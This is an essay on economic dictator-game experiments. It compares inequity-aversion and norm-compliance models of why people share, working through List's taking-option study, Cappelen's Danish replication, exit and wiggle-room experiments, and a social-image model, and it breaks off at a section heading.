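# Inequity aversion or norm compliance: what economic experiments show about why people share, and which model artificial agents should copy

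## What do the two theories say, and where do they disagree?

The dictator game is an economic experiment in which one person, the dictator, decides alone how to divide a sum of money with another person, the recipient. The two are usually anonymous strangers who play once, so the dictator cannot hope for a favour in return and has no reputation to protect. The dictator's endowment (the money a person holds before the dictator chooses) is often $10, which the experimenter provides as a windfall. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all of it.

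Most people in dictator games give some of the money away. In 1986, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler ran the first version in economics with hypothetical money, and three-quarters of their students chose to split $20 evenly with another student rather than keep $18 (recounted in List 2007, *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*). Forsythe and colleagues later used real money, and their dictators gave away about a fifth of it on average. *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences* (Carpenter and Robbett 2022) puts the typical share at 20 to 30 per cent, citing *Dictator games* (Engel 2011), a statistical synthesis of earlier experiments.

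Dictators who give in this way can still be rational. Cox, List and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice*, point out that the standard theory of preferences doesn't specify what a person values. The same mathematics can describe my preferences between my hotdogs and my hamburgers, or between my hamburgers and yours. So the experiments refute the assumption of selfishness but leave open what should replace it. One answer is that dictators care how the money ends up distributed, and the other is that they care whether they are acting appropriately.

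The dispute is still open. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, suggest that because hardly anyone outside a laboratory receives a windfall to share with a stranger, dictators have no experience to draw on and may respond to whatever norm they perceive. The answer affects how experimental results can be used. If a gift reveals a stable taste for certain distributions, an economist can measure that taste once and apply it to wages or taxes, and an engineer can copy it into an artificial agent. If it instead reveals respect for a norm, the measurement is of little use in another setting until someone finds out what the norm is there.

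### Caring about the distribution

A distributional preference depends only on how much each person ends up with. The best-known example dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people are inequity averse: they dislike having less than others, and they also dislike having more. For two people, where x is one's own payoff and y is the other person's, the utility function is

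U(x, y) = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

Each dollar of the gap lowers a person's utility by α when the other person has more and by β when the other person has less. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and that α is at least as large as β, since people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead.

Someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With a β of 1, the same person would be willing to throw a dollar away just to narrow the gap. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they set an upper limit on β. They set no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 would pay a dollar to make the richer person lose $1.25.

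Now take a dictator with $10 who gives away s dollars. As long as s is at most 5, the dictator keeps 10 − s, the recipient gets s, and the gap between them is 10 − 2s. Utility is therefore

U = (10 − s) − β(10 − 2s) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Each dollar given costs the dictator one dollar and shrinks the gap by two, which is worth 2β. If β is above one half, every dollar given is a gain, and the dictator goes on giving until the money is evenly split. If β is below one half, every dollar given is a loss and the dictator keeps everything. Beyond the even split the dictator would be paying to fall behind, so nobody gives more than half. (At exactly one half, all gifts from $0 to $5 are equally good.)

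If the utility lost from being ahead rises in a straight line with the gap, the model cannot explain a gift of $2 out of $10, yet such gifts are common. Fehr and Schmidt report that in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 20 per cent of dictators gave nothing, another 20 per cent gave half, and the remaining 60 per cent gave something in between. They describe their prediction as "clearly refuted by the data". They fix this by letting the loss grow faster as the gap widens. If, for example, the loss is the square of the gap divided by 24, a dictator who keeps all $10 has a utility of about 5.8, an even split gives 5, and a gift of $2 gives 6.5, the highest possible. The change is small and preserves the model's main results in other games, but it also lets the model fit almost any gift between nothing and half.

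Other economists accept that people care about distributions and disagree about which ones they like. Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, published in 2002, write utility as a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U = (1 − w) · x + w · y

The weight w that a person puts on the other's payoff is ρ when the person is ahead and σ when behind. The model also has a term for retaliation, which drops out here because a recipient does nothing to retaliate against. Fehr and Schmidt's model is the special case in which ρ is β and σ is −α, so the person values the other's money when ahead and resents it when behind. If both weights are positive and ρ is larger, the person wants everyone to have more and cares most about whoever has least. If both are negative, the person is competitive.

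The difference shows up in choices where helping means falling behind. In one of Charness and Rabin's tasks, half of the subjects chose 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person over 400 each, which no one with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would do. However, Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, cite a meta-analysis of dictator experiments by Nunnari and Pozzi that does fit inequity aversion. The average weight on the other person's payoff was 0.387 when ahead and −0.266 when behind. Because 0.387 is below one half, identical people with that weight would keep the whole $10 in the linear model, although each would pay a dollar to give a poorer person two. Explaining ordinary giving requires a nonlinear model or people with different weights, and probably both.

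Psychologists have their own measure, social value orientation. Subjects choose repeatedly between pairs of sums, one for themselves and one for another person, and researchers use the choices to classify them as, for example, cooperative (wanting the largest joint total), altruistic (wanting the most for the other) or competitive (wanting the largest lead). This measure also considers only payoffs. Fehr and Charness object that it cannot identify inequity aversion, because it treats a person as either well disposed to the other or envious, whereas an inequity-averse person is well disposed when ahead and envious when behind.

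### Caring about the act

The rival theory begins with social norms, which Krupka and Weber's *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013) defines as shared perceptions, within a population, of how appropriate different actions are. Because norms apply to actions, two actions with the same result can differ in appropriateness. Appropriateness is also a matter of degree. For example, being five minutes late is a small breach when meeting friends at a bar and a larger one at a funeral.

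Norms in this sense are injunctive, which means they concern what people should do. Descriptive norms concern what most people do. Krupka and Weber accept that both affect behaviour, but their model uses only injunctive norms. The two differ in the dictator game. People regard an even split as the most appropriate choice, but only about a fifth of the dictators in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues chose it, and most gave less.

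Krupka and Weber write the utility of an action a as

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the action brings the dictator, and V is the value the dictator places on that money. N(a) is the action's appropriateness rating, which runs from −1 for very socially inappropriate to 1 for very socially appropriate. The norm weight γ is how much the dictator cares about appropriateness, and it varies from person to person. A dictator whose γ is zero chooses the action that brings them the most money. The recipient's payoff is not in the formula, so it can affect the choice only through the ratings, if people judge actions by what they do to the recipient.

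An example with invented ratings shows how this can lead people to give. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility, and people rate keeping all $10 at −1, giving $3 at 0.6 and giving $5 at 1. For a dictator with a γ of 3, keeping everything is worth 10 − 3 = 7, giving $3 is worth 7 + 1.8 = 8.8, and giving $5 is worth 5 + 3 = 8. This dictator gives $3, because the higher rating adds 4.8 units of utility, more than the 3 given up. Giving another $2 would add only 1.2.

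Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, use a simpler version with a single right action and a cost for straying from it. They set the sum to be divided at 2 and let x be the amount the dictator keeps. If the norm is to split evenly, utility is

U(x) = x − φ · g(|x − 1|)

|x − 1| is the distance between what the dictator does and what the norm prescribes. The function g converts that distance into a loss of utility. It is convex, so each further step away from the norm reduces utility more than the one before. The parameter φ plays the role of γ, measuring how sensitive a person is to breaking a norm. People with a very high φ give exactly half, those with a very low φ give nothing, and the rest give something in between.

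Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also consider a dictator who has earned the right to divide the money, where the norm may well be to keep it. If so, the people who care most about following norms and those who care least both keep everything, because sensitivity to norms makes people generous only where the norm is to be generous.

### Why ordinary giving cannot settle the matter

In the standard dictator game, the even split is both the only outcome without inequality and the action people consider most appropriate. A dictator who gives half may therefore be trying to avoid inequality or to follow a norm. The same is true of a dictator who gives $2 but cares less about equality or the norm.

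In Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's version of the game, a dictator who keeps x leaves 2 − x for the recipient, so the dictator is ahead by 2(x − 1). The distance from the norm is exactly half of that gap. Replacing "distance from the norm" with "half the gap" turns their formula into Fehr and Schmidt's model with a curved penalty for being ahead. The two are then the same function within this game, and no amount of data on ordinary gifts could tell them apart. Differences between people don't help either, because one economist can record a high β where another records a high φ.

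To distinguish between the theories, an experimenter has to change something that affects the predictions of one but not the other. There are two ways to do this.

### Keeping the payoffs and changing the act

The first method keeps the possible final payoffs the same but changes what the dictator must do to reach them. Krupka and Weber compare the standard game with what they call a bully game. In the standard game, the dictator starts with $10, the recipient starts with nothing, and the dictator may give. In the bully game, both start with $5, and the dictator may give or take up to $5. In whole dollars, both games allow the same eleven divisions, from $10 for the dictator and nothing for the recipient to the reverse.

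If dictators care only about final payoffs, they must choose the same division in both games, unless they like two or more divisions equally. This holds for linear and nonlinear inequity aversion, altruism, spite, and any other preference that depends only on the two final sums, so the test requires fewer assumptions about the exact shape of people's preferences than most tests in this field.

A case with two actions shows how a norm-follower can differ from an inequity-averse person. Suppose the only possible results are $8 for the dictator and $2 for the recipient, or $5 each.

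- In the first situation the dictator holds all $10 and must hand over either $2 or $5. Suppose people rate handing over $2 at 0 and handing over $5 at 1.
- In the second, each person holds $5 and the dictator either takes $3 or leaves things alone. Suppose people rate taking $3 at −1 and leaving things alone at 1.

For an inequity-averse dictator, the unequal result is worth 8 − 6β and the equal one is worth 5. In both situations, the dictator picks the unequal result if β is below one half.

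For a dictator with norm-dependent utility and a γ of 2, the first situation is a choice between 8 + 0 = 8 and 5 + 2 = 7, so the dictator hands over $2 and keeps $8. The second is a choice between 8 − 2 = 6 and 5 + 2 = 7, so the dictator leaves the money alone. The dollar amounts are the same in both situations, but the choice changes because it depends on whether the difference between the two ratings, multiplied by γ, exceeds the $3 at stake. The result would be the same if the fair act had become more admirable instead of the selfish act becoming more shameful, as in Krupka and Weber's own abstract example.

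Not every norm-follower will change their behaviour between the two situations. With these ratings, a dictator whose γ is below 1.5 keeps $8 in both, one whose γ is above 3 chooses equality in both, and only those in between switch. So although a change in behaviour refutes a purely distributional motive, the absence of a change doesn't rule out norm-following. It may mean only that few dictators had a γ in that range, or that people judged the two acts alike.

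### Adding an option

The second way is to enlarge the option set, the full list of actions open to the dictator, and see whether choices among the old options change. Cox and colleagues use a principle called the Contraction Axiom. If someone chooses an option from a large set, they should choose it again from any smaller set that still contains it. It follows that adding options may leave a choice unchanged or move it to a new option, but should not move it to a different old one. For example, a diner who prefers soup to salad has no reason to switch to salad after learning that pasta is also available.

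Suppose the recipient also has a few dollars, and a dictator who can give anything from $0 to $5 gives $2. The experimenter then adds the option of taking $1 from the recipient. A dictator who ranks final payoffs consistently will either still give $2 or take the dollar. The dictator will not switch to giving $1 or nothing, because both were available before and the dictator chose $2 instead.

The leading distributional models are stricter still. Levati, Nicholas and Rai (2011) show in *Testing the Framework of Other-Regarding Preferences* that these models share assumptions that make preferences along a line of possible divisions single-peaked. This means a person has one favourite division and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, a dictator who can give 0, 5 or 10 out of 20 and most prefers to give 10 must prefer giving 5 to giving 0. Someone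 who would like to give 10, or failing that nothing, does not fit these models.

For the dictator who gave $2, the peak is at $2. Giving nothing is worse, and taking a dollar must be worse still because it is further from the peak in the same direction. The option to take should therefore not tempt this dictator. It can tempt only dictators who were already giving nothing, because the old rules may have kept them from taking money they wanted.

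Neither restriction need apply to a norm-follower, because the new option can change the ratings of the old ones. Giving nothing is the meanest option when a dictator can only choose how much to give, but once the dictator can also take, taking is meaner, and people may judge giving nothing less harshly.

| Behaviour of a dictator who gave $2 before the taking option | Any consistent ranking of payoffs | Single-peaked ranking of payoffs | Norm-dependent utility |
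|---|---|---|---|
| Still gives $2 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Takes $1 | Possible | Ruled out | Possible |
| Gives $1 or nothing | Ruled out | Ruled out | Possible if the ratings change |

Experimenters often put different people in each version of the game, and then they must compare proportions. If everyone's ranking is consistent, adding an option should not make any old option more popular. If everyone's ranking also has a single peak, the share of dictators who give something should not change. List found that this share fell sharply when dictators could take a dollar.

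A fall of that kind is strong evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's model and its close relatives. It is weaker evidence against distributional preferences in general, because not everyone's preferences seem to have a single peak. Levati and colleagues had students in Jena rank five possible divisions of money in several dictator and trust games. In the baseline game, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings have a single peak. Between 54 and 79 per cent of the students, depending on the version, gave a single-peaked ranking, which is far more than chance would produce. The exceptions were more common among students who cared about the other person's payoff than among selfish ones. A dictator whose first choice is to take the dollar, whose second is to give $2, and whose last is to give nothing would stop giving as soon as taking became possible, even if no norm affected the decision.

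## What happens to giving when dictators may also take?

List ran his experiment in spring 2005 with undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Dictators and recipients sat in separate rooms, and everyone had $5. Each dictator had another $5 and decided how much of it to pass to an anonymous recipient, in steps of 50 cents. The experiment had four versions, and each person took part in only one.

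- In the baseline, dictators could only give, from nothing up to $5.
- In the $1 version, they could also take $1 from the recipient.
- In the $5 version, they could take anything up to $5, so the range was the same in both directions.
- The earnings version had the same range as the $5 version, but the money was not a windfall. Dictators and recipients first spent half an hour sorting and handling mail for a charity's fund-raising campaign. List paid the dictators $10 for this and the recipients $5.

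| Version | Dictators | Share who gave something | Median transfer | Mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| $1 version | 46 | 35% | $0.00 | $0.33 |
| $5 version | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| Earnings version | 47 | 6% | $0.00 | −$1.00 |

A negative transfer means the dictator took money. Letting dictators take $1 halved the share who gave, and letting them take $5 left only five givers out of 50.

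Even so, many dictators did not make the most selfish choice. The median in the $5 version was −$4.50, so at least half of the dictators left the recipient something. In the earnings version, 66 per cent neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything.

### What inequity aversion predicts

Before the dictator chooses, the dictator has $10 and the recipient has $5. A gift of s dollars leaves them with 10 − s and 5 + s, so the gap between them is 5 − 2s. As long as the dictator is not behind, Fehr and Schmidt's linear model gives

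U = (10 − s) − β(5 − 2s) = 10 − 5β + (2β − 1)s

A dictator with a β above one half gives $2.50, which leaves both people with $7.50. A dictator with a β below one half chooses the lowest s the rules allow. This dictator gives nothing in the baseline and takes as much as possible in the other versions, where s can be negative.

This model predicts that the 71 per cent of dictators who give when they cannot take will still give when they can take a dollar. That would be about 33 of the 46 dictators in the $1 version, but 16 gave something. In the $5 version the model predicts about 35 givers, and there were five.

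The model also fails for the people who did not give. Under the model, anyone who keeps the whole $10 in the baseline should take as much as they can once taking is possible, so only someone whose β is exactly one half should stay at zero. Yet two-thirds of the dictators in the earnings version chose zero. A curved penalty for being ahead could make $10 and $5 a person's favourite division, but it doesn't explain why so many people would share that favourite. That division stands out only because it is the one where the dictator leaves the recipient's money alone.

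Every comparison with ordinary giving depends on the baseline group, which had only 24 dictators. Of these, 17 gave something, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 51 to 85 per cent. In the $1 version, 16 out of 46 gave, and the interval runs from about 23 to 49 per cent. The two intervals don't overlap, and List also found a significant difference in his own test. The baseline group wasn't unusually generous, since more than 60 per cent of dictators give something in most experiments of this kind. The fall in giving is probably not due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

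### Did more people give exactly nothing?

Consistent preferences with more than one peak could still explain the fall in giving. Even under such preferences, adding a new option should not make an existing one more popular. The relevant existing option is giving exactly nothing, which 7 of the 24 baseline dictators (29 per cent) chose.

List's table of results does not show how many dictators neither gave nor took in the $1 version, but his averages allow a rough estimate. The 16 givers gave an average of 31 per cent of $5, or about $25 in total. The mean transfer across all 46 dictators was $0.33, or only about $15 in total, so about ten dictators must have taken a dollar. That leaves about 20, or 43 per cent, who neither gave nor took.

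The share of dictators choosing zero seems to have risen, from 29 to 43 per cent. That share might rise if dictators follow norms, but it should not if they choose consistently. However, with groups of 24 and 46, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The earnings version is a better test of distributional preferences as a whole. It offered the same final payoffs as the $5 version, so dictators who cared only about how the money was distributed should have made the same choices in both. But at least half of the dictators with windfall money took $4.50 or more, while fewer than three in ten of those with earned money took anything.

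Dictators and recipients both sorted mail for half an hour, so subtracting the effort from both payoffs leaves the gap between them unchanged. A defender of distributional preferences therefore can't easily explain the lack of giving by saying that the work changed what people count as their payoff. If anything, a dictator who believed in equal pay for equal work should have given the recipient $2.50, and only three of the 47 gave anything. The behaviour looks more like respect for a rule that people may keep what they have earned and should leave other people's earnings alone.

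Dictators also give less when they have earned the money, even in games where they cannot take. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren, in *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), let dictators earn either $10 or $40 in a quiz and hid each person's choice even from the experimenter. More than nine in ten dictators gave nothing.

### A norm, or an artefact of the laboratory?

List explains his results with what he calls moral costs. Suppose that taking any amount causes a person discomfort equivalent to losing M dollars. That person will take $1 only if M is below 1, but will take $5 if M is below 5. Nearly twice as many dictators took the full $5 in the $5 version as took the dollar in the $1 version, as one would expect if M lies between 1 and 5 for a good number of people.

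A cost of taking cannot explain why people stopped giving, though, because it only makes taking less attractive. List needs another cost, attached to giving nothing, and it has to shrink once the dictator could do something worse. He suggests that the option to take gives dictators the "moral authority" to keep their money. He offers this as speculation, since he did not measure what his subjects thought appropriate. (Krupka and Weber later did collect appropriateness ratings for his options.)

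Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from similar evidence, some of which predates List's. In the game closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Bardsley also compared give-only games with take-only games that started from the same holdings. A dictator with single-peaked preferences who gives in the first should take nothing in the second. Bardsley found instead that letting people take could reverse their generosity.

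He considers two explanations. One, which is close to List's view, is that how people evaluate an option depends on the other options available. The other, which he thinks the data favour, is that giving in dictator games is an artefact of experimentation. Subjects work out what an experimenter expects of them from cues that psychologists call "demand characteristics". A student who has just received an unexplained $5 and is asked how much of it to pass on can guess that the study is about giving, but that guess changes if the question also mentions taking.

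List's account of the standard game is similar. He notes that an authority figure hands the subject money and then asks whether the subject wants to share it. He also wonders why students who send cash to anonymous strangers in a laboratory so rarely do it anywhere else. He suspects that with full anonymity and suitable wording, nearly everyone in the $5 version would take all $5. Neither he nor Bardsley believes that the gifts reveal a fixed taste for certain distributions.

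List and Bardsley differ over what the gifts reveal. If List is right, the laboratory triggers the same responsiveness to norms that leads people to help an old lady across the street, and the dictator game is a useful, if odd, way to study it. If giving is an artefact of the experiment, the game mostly measures how people behave towards experimenters. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people who do what the experimenter seems to want may be following a norm about how to behave as a research subject. Bardsley himself concludes that economists should not exclude context-specific norms.

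### Does the option to take suggest that the money is yours?

*Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) tested a further explanation, with no experimenter in the room. The games were run over the internet with adults aged 21 to 84, whom Denmark's national statistics office had invited at random. Only that office could link a participant's login code to a name. The study had 430 dictators in four groups of just over 100, each more than four times the size of List's baseline group.

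The dictator started with 200 kroner and the recipient with 100, about $50 in total. Some dictators could give up to 100 kroner, and others could also take up to 100. The option to take reduced the share of dictators who gave something from 73.9 to 33.9 per cent. Dictators gave 29 kroner on average without this option and took a net 21 with it. The effect did not differ significantly by sex, age or education.

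These results rule out the idea that the effect List and Bardsley found is limited to students, or to people with a researcher nearby. Part of the artefact objection remains, because dictators still saw a question on screen about what portion of the money to transfer, and that question can hint at what is expected. The results do suggest that the hint, if there is one, influences middle-aged Danes at home about as much as students in a laboratory.

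A further explanation is that the option to take changes dictators' beliefs about who owns the money, while their views about fair sharing stay the same. When nobody has earned the money, a dictator may be unsure whose it is. A dictator who can only give may think that both people have an equal claim to the total and so share it. If the same dictator learns that they may also take the recipient's money, they may conclude that the experimenter regards all of it as the dictator's.

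To test this, Cappelen and colleagues had two of the four groups earn the money. Participants in these groups counted coloured cells in a grid and earned 150 kroner if they gave 12 correct answers within five minutes. Since both people in a pair had done the same work for the same pay, there was little doubt about who deserved what. Adding the option to take still reduced the share of dictators who gave from 70.8 to 35.6 per cent, almost the same effect as in the other two groups. The effect should have been much smaller if the option worked by suggesting ownership.

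The result is more striking because the dictators still started with 200 kroner and the recipients with 100. A gift of 50 would only have restored what each person had earned, yet barely a third of dictators gave anything when they could also take.

List's experiment could not settle this. He paid dictators twice as much as recipients for the same task, so people could reasonably disagree about what each deserved. He also had no group that earned its money and could give but not take.

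The two studies conflict on whether earning matters, since dictators in Maryland were much less willing to take money the recipient had earned, while those in Denmark took about as much either way. The mean transfer in Denmark was −24 kroner with earned money and −21 without. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that their dictators saw the two people as having equal claims even to windfall money, so working for it did not change those claims. The procedures may also matter, because half an hour of sorting mail in Maryland probably created a stronger sense of ownership than a few minutes of counting cells in Denmark, and the Danish procedure pooled the two people's earnings before dividing them again. A rule against taking earned money therefore does not seem to hold everywhere.

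Cappelen and colleagues are left with two explanations. One is List's, that the norm depends on which options are available. The other is that people give to show that they are not entirely selfish. When dictators can only give, a gift is the only way to show this, but when they can also take, leaving the money alone is enough. Since the choices were anonymous, dictators would mostly be showing this to themselves. Both explanations predict the same behaviour here. Other economists have proposed more, including a private pleasure in giving and a reference point at the starting division.

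### Does the effect hold across experiments?

Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games seemed at first to contradict these findings, because it reported no significant effect of an option to take. In *A reproduction and replication of Engel's meta-study of dictator game experiments*, Zhang and Ortmann (2012) repeated the analysis with Engel's data and then with their own. Most of his results held up, but the one for the option to take depended on how the analyst classified the studies. Their published comment, *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (Zhang and Ortmann, 2013), reports that the option reduces giving by an amount both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

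Experimenters study taking in two ways, with opposite results, so an analysis that pooled them would average a fall in generosity with a rise. List, Bardsley, and Cappelen and colleagues add the option to take to a game in which dictators can already give, and generosity falls. In other experiments the recipient starts with all the money and the dictator decides how much to remove, so the possible final payoffs are the same as in the standard game. In *Taking games*, Flage (2024) combines 39 experiments of this second kind and finds that recipients end up with about 35.5 per cent of the money, compared with 27.5 per cent when dictators give.

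### Do other people punish taking?

If taking breaks a norm, people with no stake might pay to punish it. *Rarer Actions* (Halliday, 2011) tested this with students at the University of Cape Town. The dictator, the recipient and a third party each had 20 points, worth one rand apiece. The dictator had another 80 and could give the recipient up to 40. The third party had another 40, and each point they spent on punishment cost the dictator three. Third parties said in advance how much they would spend for each possible transfer. In a separate version, the dictator could also take up to 20 points from the recipient.

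As in earlier experiments, fewer dictators gave when they could also take. The share who gave something fell from 65 per cent of 34 dictators to 29 per cent of 31. The share who gave exactly nothing also fell, from about 35 per cent to 6.5 per cent, and 32 per cent of those who could take took the full 20 points. Consistent choosers whose preferences have more than one peak could produce this pattern, so the South African data do not support the rise at zero that List's averages suggest. Halliday thinks the difference may come from the range of options, since the midpoint was zero in List's $5 version and a gift of 10 in Cape Town.

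When dictators could also take, the largest gift rose from 35 points to 40, and the average gift among those who gave rose from about 13 to about 21. These increases count against the idea that people simply choose a point partway along whatever range the experimenter offers, because extending the range downwards should then have lowered all the gifts. Some of the rise in the average may only mean that the less generous givers had switched to taking.

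Third parties punished taking more heavily than anything else. They spent an average of 8.7 points punishing a dictator who took all 20 points, and that dictator lost about 26 as a result. Taking was still profitable, because a dictator who transferred nothing already lost about 13 points to punishment. Taking the full amount therefore gained 20 points and added only about 13 in penalties.

A norm would produce heavier punishment of taking, but so would inequity aversion, because a dictator who takes everything ends up with 120 points and the recipient with none. A fairer test is to compare how third parties treated the same final payoffs in the two versions. A dictator who transfers nothing has 100 points and leaves the recipient with 20, whether or not taking was possible. Third parties spent about 5.7 points punishing this dictator when taking was impossible and 4.3 when it was possible.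 The difference is in the direction List's account predicts, since people should judge a zero transfer less harshly when the dictator could have done something worse. But there were only 35 third parties in one version and 30 in the other, and the share who punished a zero transfer did not differ significantly between the versions.

That share differed significantly at only one transfer, a gift of 40, and neither theory easily explains the difference. This gift leaves the dictator, the recipient and the third party with 60 points each, so there is no inequality to correct and no obvious norm to enforce. Yet 11 per cent of third parties paid to punish it when dictators could only give, and 40 per cent did when dictators could also take. Halliday mentions several possible explanations, including spite towards people who had the option to take. Third parties may also have been confused, since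 more than a third of them stopped punishing at one level of transfer and started again at a higher one.

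## Do people share less when they can avoid being asked?

Other experiments let the dictator avoid facing the decision. The dictator can leave before the recipient hears of the game, or can choose without finding out how the choice affects the recipient. Someone who cares how the money ends up distributed has no reason to use either option, but many dictators do.

People also avoid requests outside the dictator game. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) describe a 1973 study by Gaertner. A caller whose voice suggested that he was African American phoned white Americans, said he had spent his last dime on a wrong number, and asked them to call a tow truck for him. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to help once he had asked, but they were also more likely to hang up before he could ask.

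### Paying to leave

Dana and colleagues recruited students at Carnegie Mellon University who were already in the room for another task. The experiment had three steps.

1. Each dictator divided $10 with an anonymous person in the room, in whole dollars. The dictator expected the recipient to read the instructions afterwards and so to know what the dictator had been free to do.
2. Before passing anything on, the experimenter made the dictator an unannounced offer of $9 in place of the division.
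3. If the dictator accepted, the recipient got nothing and never heard of the game. If the dictator refused, the division went ahead and the recipient read the instructions.

In the first study, 11 of 40 dictators took the $9, and in a repeat, 9 of 21 did. Of the 43 dictators in the two studies who had planned to give something, 17 took the $9.

A dictator who leaves gets $9, and the recipient gets nothing. A dictator who stays can keep all $10, or keep $9 and give $1. Selfish and spiteful dictators would rather keep the $10 than leave. An inequity-averse dictator would rather give $1 than leave, because in Fehr and Schmidt's model keeping $9 and giving $1 is worth 9 − 8β, while leaving is worth only 9 − 9β. The argument assumes very little about people's preferences beyond their not minding an extra dollar.

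The result would be just as awkward if leaving were free, because a dictator who leaves with $10 produces the same payoffs as one who stays and keeps $10. A selfish dictator would be indifferent between the two, but a dictator who would otherwise have shared has already rejected that outcome. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that Lazear, Malmendier and Weber found that an option to leave reduced the proportion of dictators who shared from 61 to 23 per cent.

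Dictators may have taken the exit for other reasons. Some may have had second thoughts about their gift and had no other way to take it back. Others may have wanted to escape responsibility, or assumed from the offer that they were supposed to leave. Dana and colleagues tested these explanations with a private game, in which recipients would not learn where any money came from. A note would describe any gift as additional payment for the recipient's time. Only one of 24 dictators accepted the same $9 offer to leave this game, although all these other reasons for leaving still applied. The groups were small, but the difference between 43 and 4 per cent is unlikely to be chance.

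What seems to matter is what the recipient knows. Dana and colleagues suggest that dictators try to give what they think recipients expect, and they write this as

U = X − m − a · |μ − m|

X is the sum to be divided, m is the gift, μ is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and a is how much the dictator minds missing that figure. Suppose X is $10 and μ is $5. A dictator gives $5 if a is above 1, for a utility of 5, and nothing if a is below 1, for a utility of 10 − 5a. Leaving pays $9 and lowers the recipient's expectation to zero, so its utility is 9, and any dictator whose a is above 0.2 should leave. In the private game the recipient already expects nothing, so nobody should pay to leave.

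But the model predicts that more dictators will leave, and fewer will give in private, than actually did. Most of the dictators who had planned to give stayed in the ordinary game, and 13 of the 24 dictators in the private game gave something. Dana and colleagues accept that some people care about the recipient.

Other researchers have tested the role of expectations directly, by telling dictators what the recipient expects. Fehr and Charness describe the results as mixed. Some teams found that dictators give more when recipients expect more, while others found no relation. Even a clear relation would be hard to interpret, because dictators may also infer the norm from what the recipient expects.

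Norm-dependent utility can explain the exits if people think leaving quietly is less inappropriate than keeping everything in front of the recipient. Experimenters can measure whether people think this.

### Choosing not to know

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a dictator game with two options. In the baseline, option A gave the dictator 6 and the recipient 1, and option B gave them 5 each. In the hidden-information version, dictators still knew they would get 6 from A and 5 from B, but they didn't know which of two equally likely situations they were in.

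| Situation | Option A: dictator, recipient | Option B: dictator, recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 6, 1 | 5, 5 |
| No conflict | 6, 5 | 5, 1 |

Dictators could click a box, at no cost, to find out what the recipient would get from each option. In the baseline, 74 per cent chose the fair option, B. In the conflict situation of the hidden-information version, only 37.5 per cent did. Half of this group never clicked, and all of them chose A. Of those who clicked, 75 per cent chose B, almost exactly the baseline rate.

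An inequity-averse dictator should want to click. In the linear model, a dictator whose β is above 0.2 prefers 5 each to 6 for themselves and 1 for the recipient. If β is 0.5, choosing A without looking is worth 3.5 half the time and 5.5 the other half, or 4.5 on average. A dictator who looks first can choose B when there is a conflict, for 5, and A when there is none, for 5.5, which averages 5.25. The click is therefore worth 0.75 to this dictator, but nothing to a selfish one, who would choose A either way. Only 26 per cent chose selfishly in the baseline, too few to account for the half who stayed ignorant.

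Hidden information is an example of moral wiggle room, a feature of a situation that lets people act selfishly without plainly choosing an unfair result. Dana, Weber and Kuang also tested another kind, in which a computer would choose at random between the fair and unfair options if the dictator took too long. The recipient would not know whether the dictator or the computer had chosen. Dictators had ample time, yet 7 of 29 let it run out. Of the other 22, 12 chose the unfair option.

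That excuse worked less well once the other person had helped or harmed the decision-maker. Van der Weele and colleagues added the same kind of timer to a trust game, where one player can send money that the experimenter triples and the other decides whether to return some. They also added it to a game where one player can take money and the other can pay to punish the taking. The timer changed neither how often people repaid trust nor how often they punished, and the computer made only two of the 256 decisions it could have made. These results cover only one excuse, but they suggest that dictator giving is easier to disrupt than people's tendency to repay kindness and punish harm.

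### Wanting to look fair

Dana, Weber and Kuang conclude that many people are fair because they "intrinsically dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or others". This explanation is an alternative to both inequity aversion and norm compliance. It includes both social-image concern, which is the desire to be thought well of by others, and self-image concern, which is the desire to think well of oneself.

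Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, give the social version a mathematical form. They start from a weakness in inequity aversion. If the penalty for being ahead is smoothly curved, as it must be to explain smaller gifts, nobody should give exactly half, because near an even split, keeping an extra dollar barely increases the penalty and the dollar is worth as much as ever. In real experiments, many dictators give exactly half and few give slightly less.

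Andreoni and Bernheim set the sum to be divided at 1 and write the dictator's utility as

U = F(1 − x, m) + t · G(x − ½)

Here x is the gift, and F is the value the dictator gets from the money kept and from social image, m. G is highest at an even split and falls as the gift moves away from it in either direction. How much the dictator cares about fairness is t. Only the dictator knows t, and m is the audience's estimate of it, based on what kind of person would give x.

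Fair-minded dictators can set themselves apart by giving more, because they mind giving up money less than others do. This works only up to half. A larger gift creates inequality, which fair-minded people dislike more than others do, so it doesn't signal fairness and nobody gives it. Dictators who care a lot about fairness therefore all give exactly half. Nobody in this group gives slightly less, because saving a few cents isn't worth leaving the group the audience thinks best of.

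The model still assumes that people care about how money is divided, but adds that they want others to see that they care. The second motive depends on the first, because an even split would not make anyone look fair if nobody cared about equality.

### Hiding behind chance

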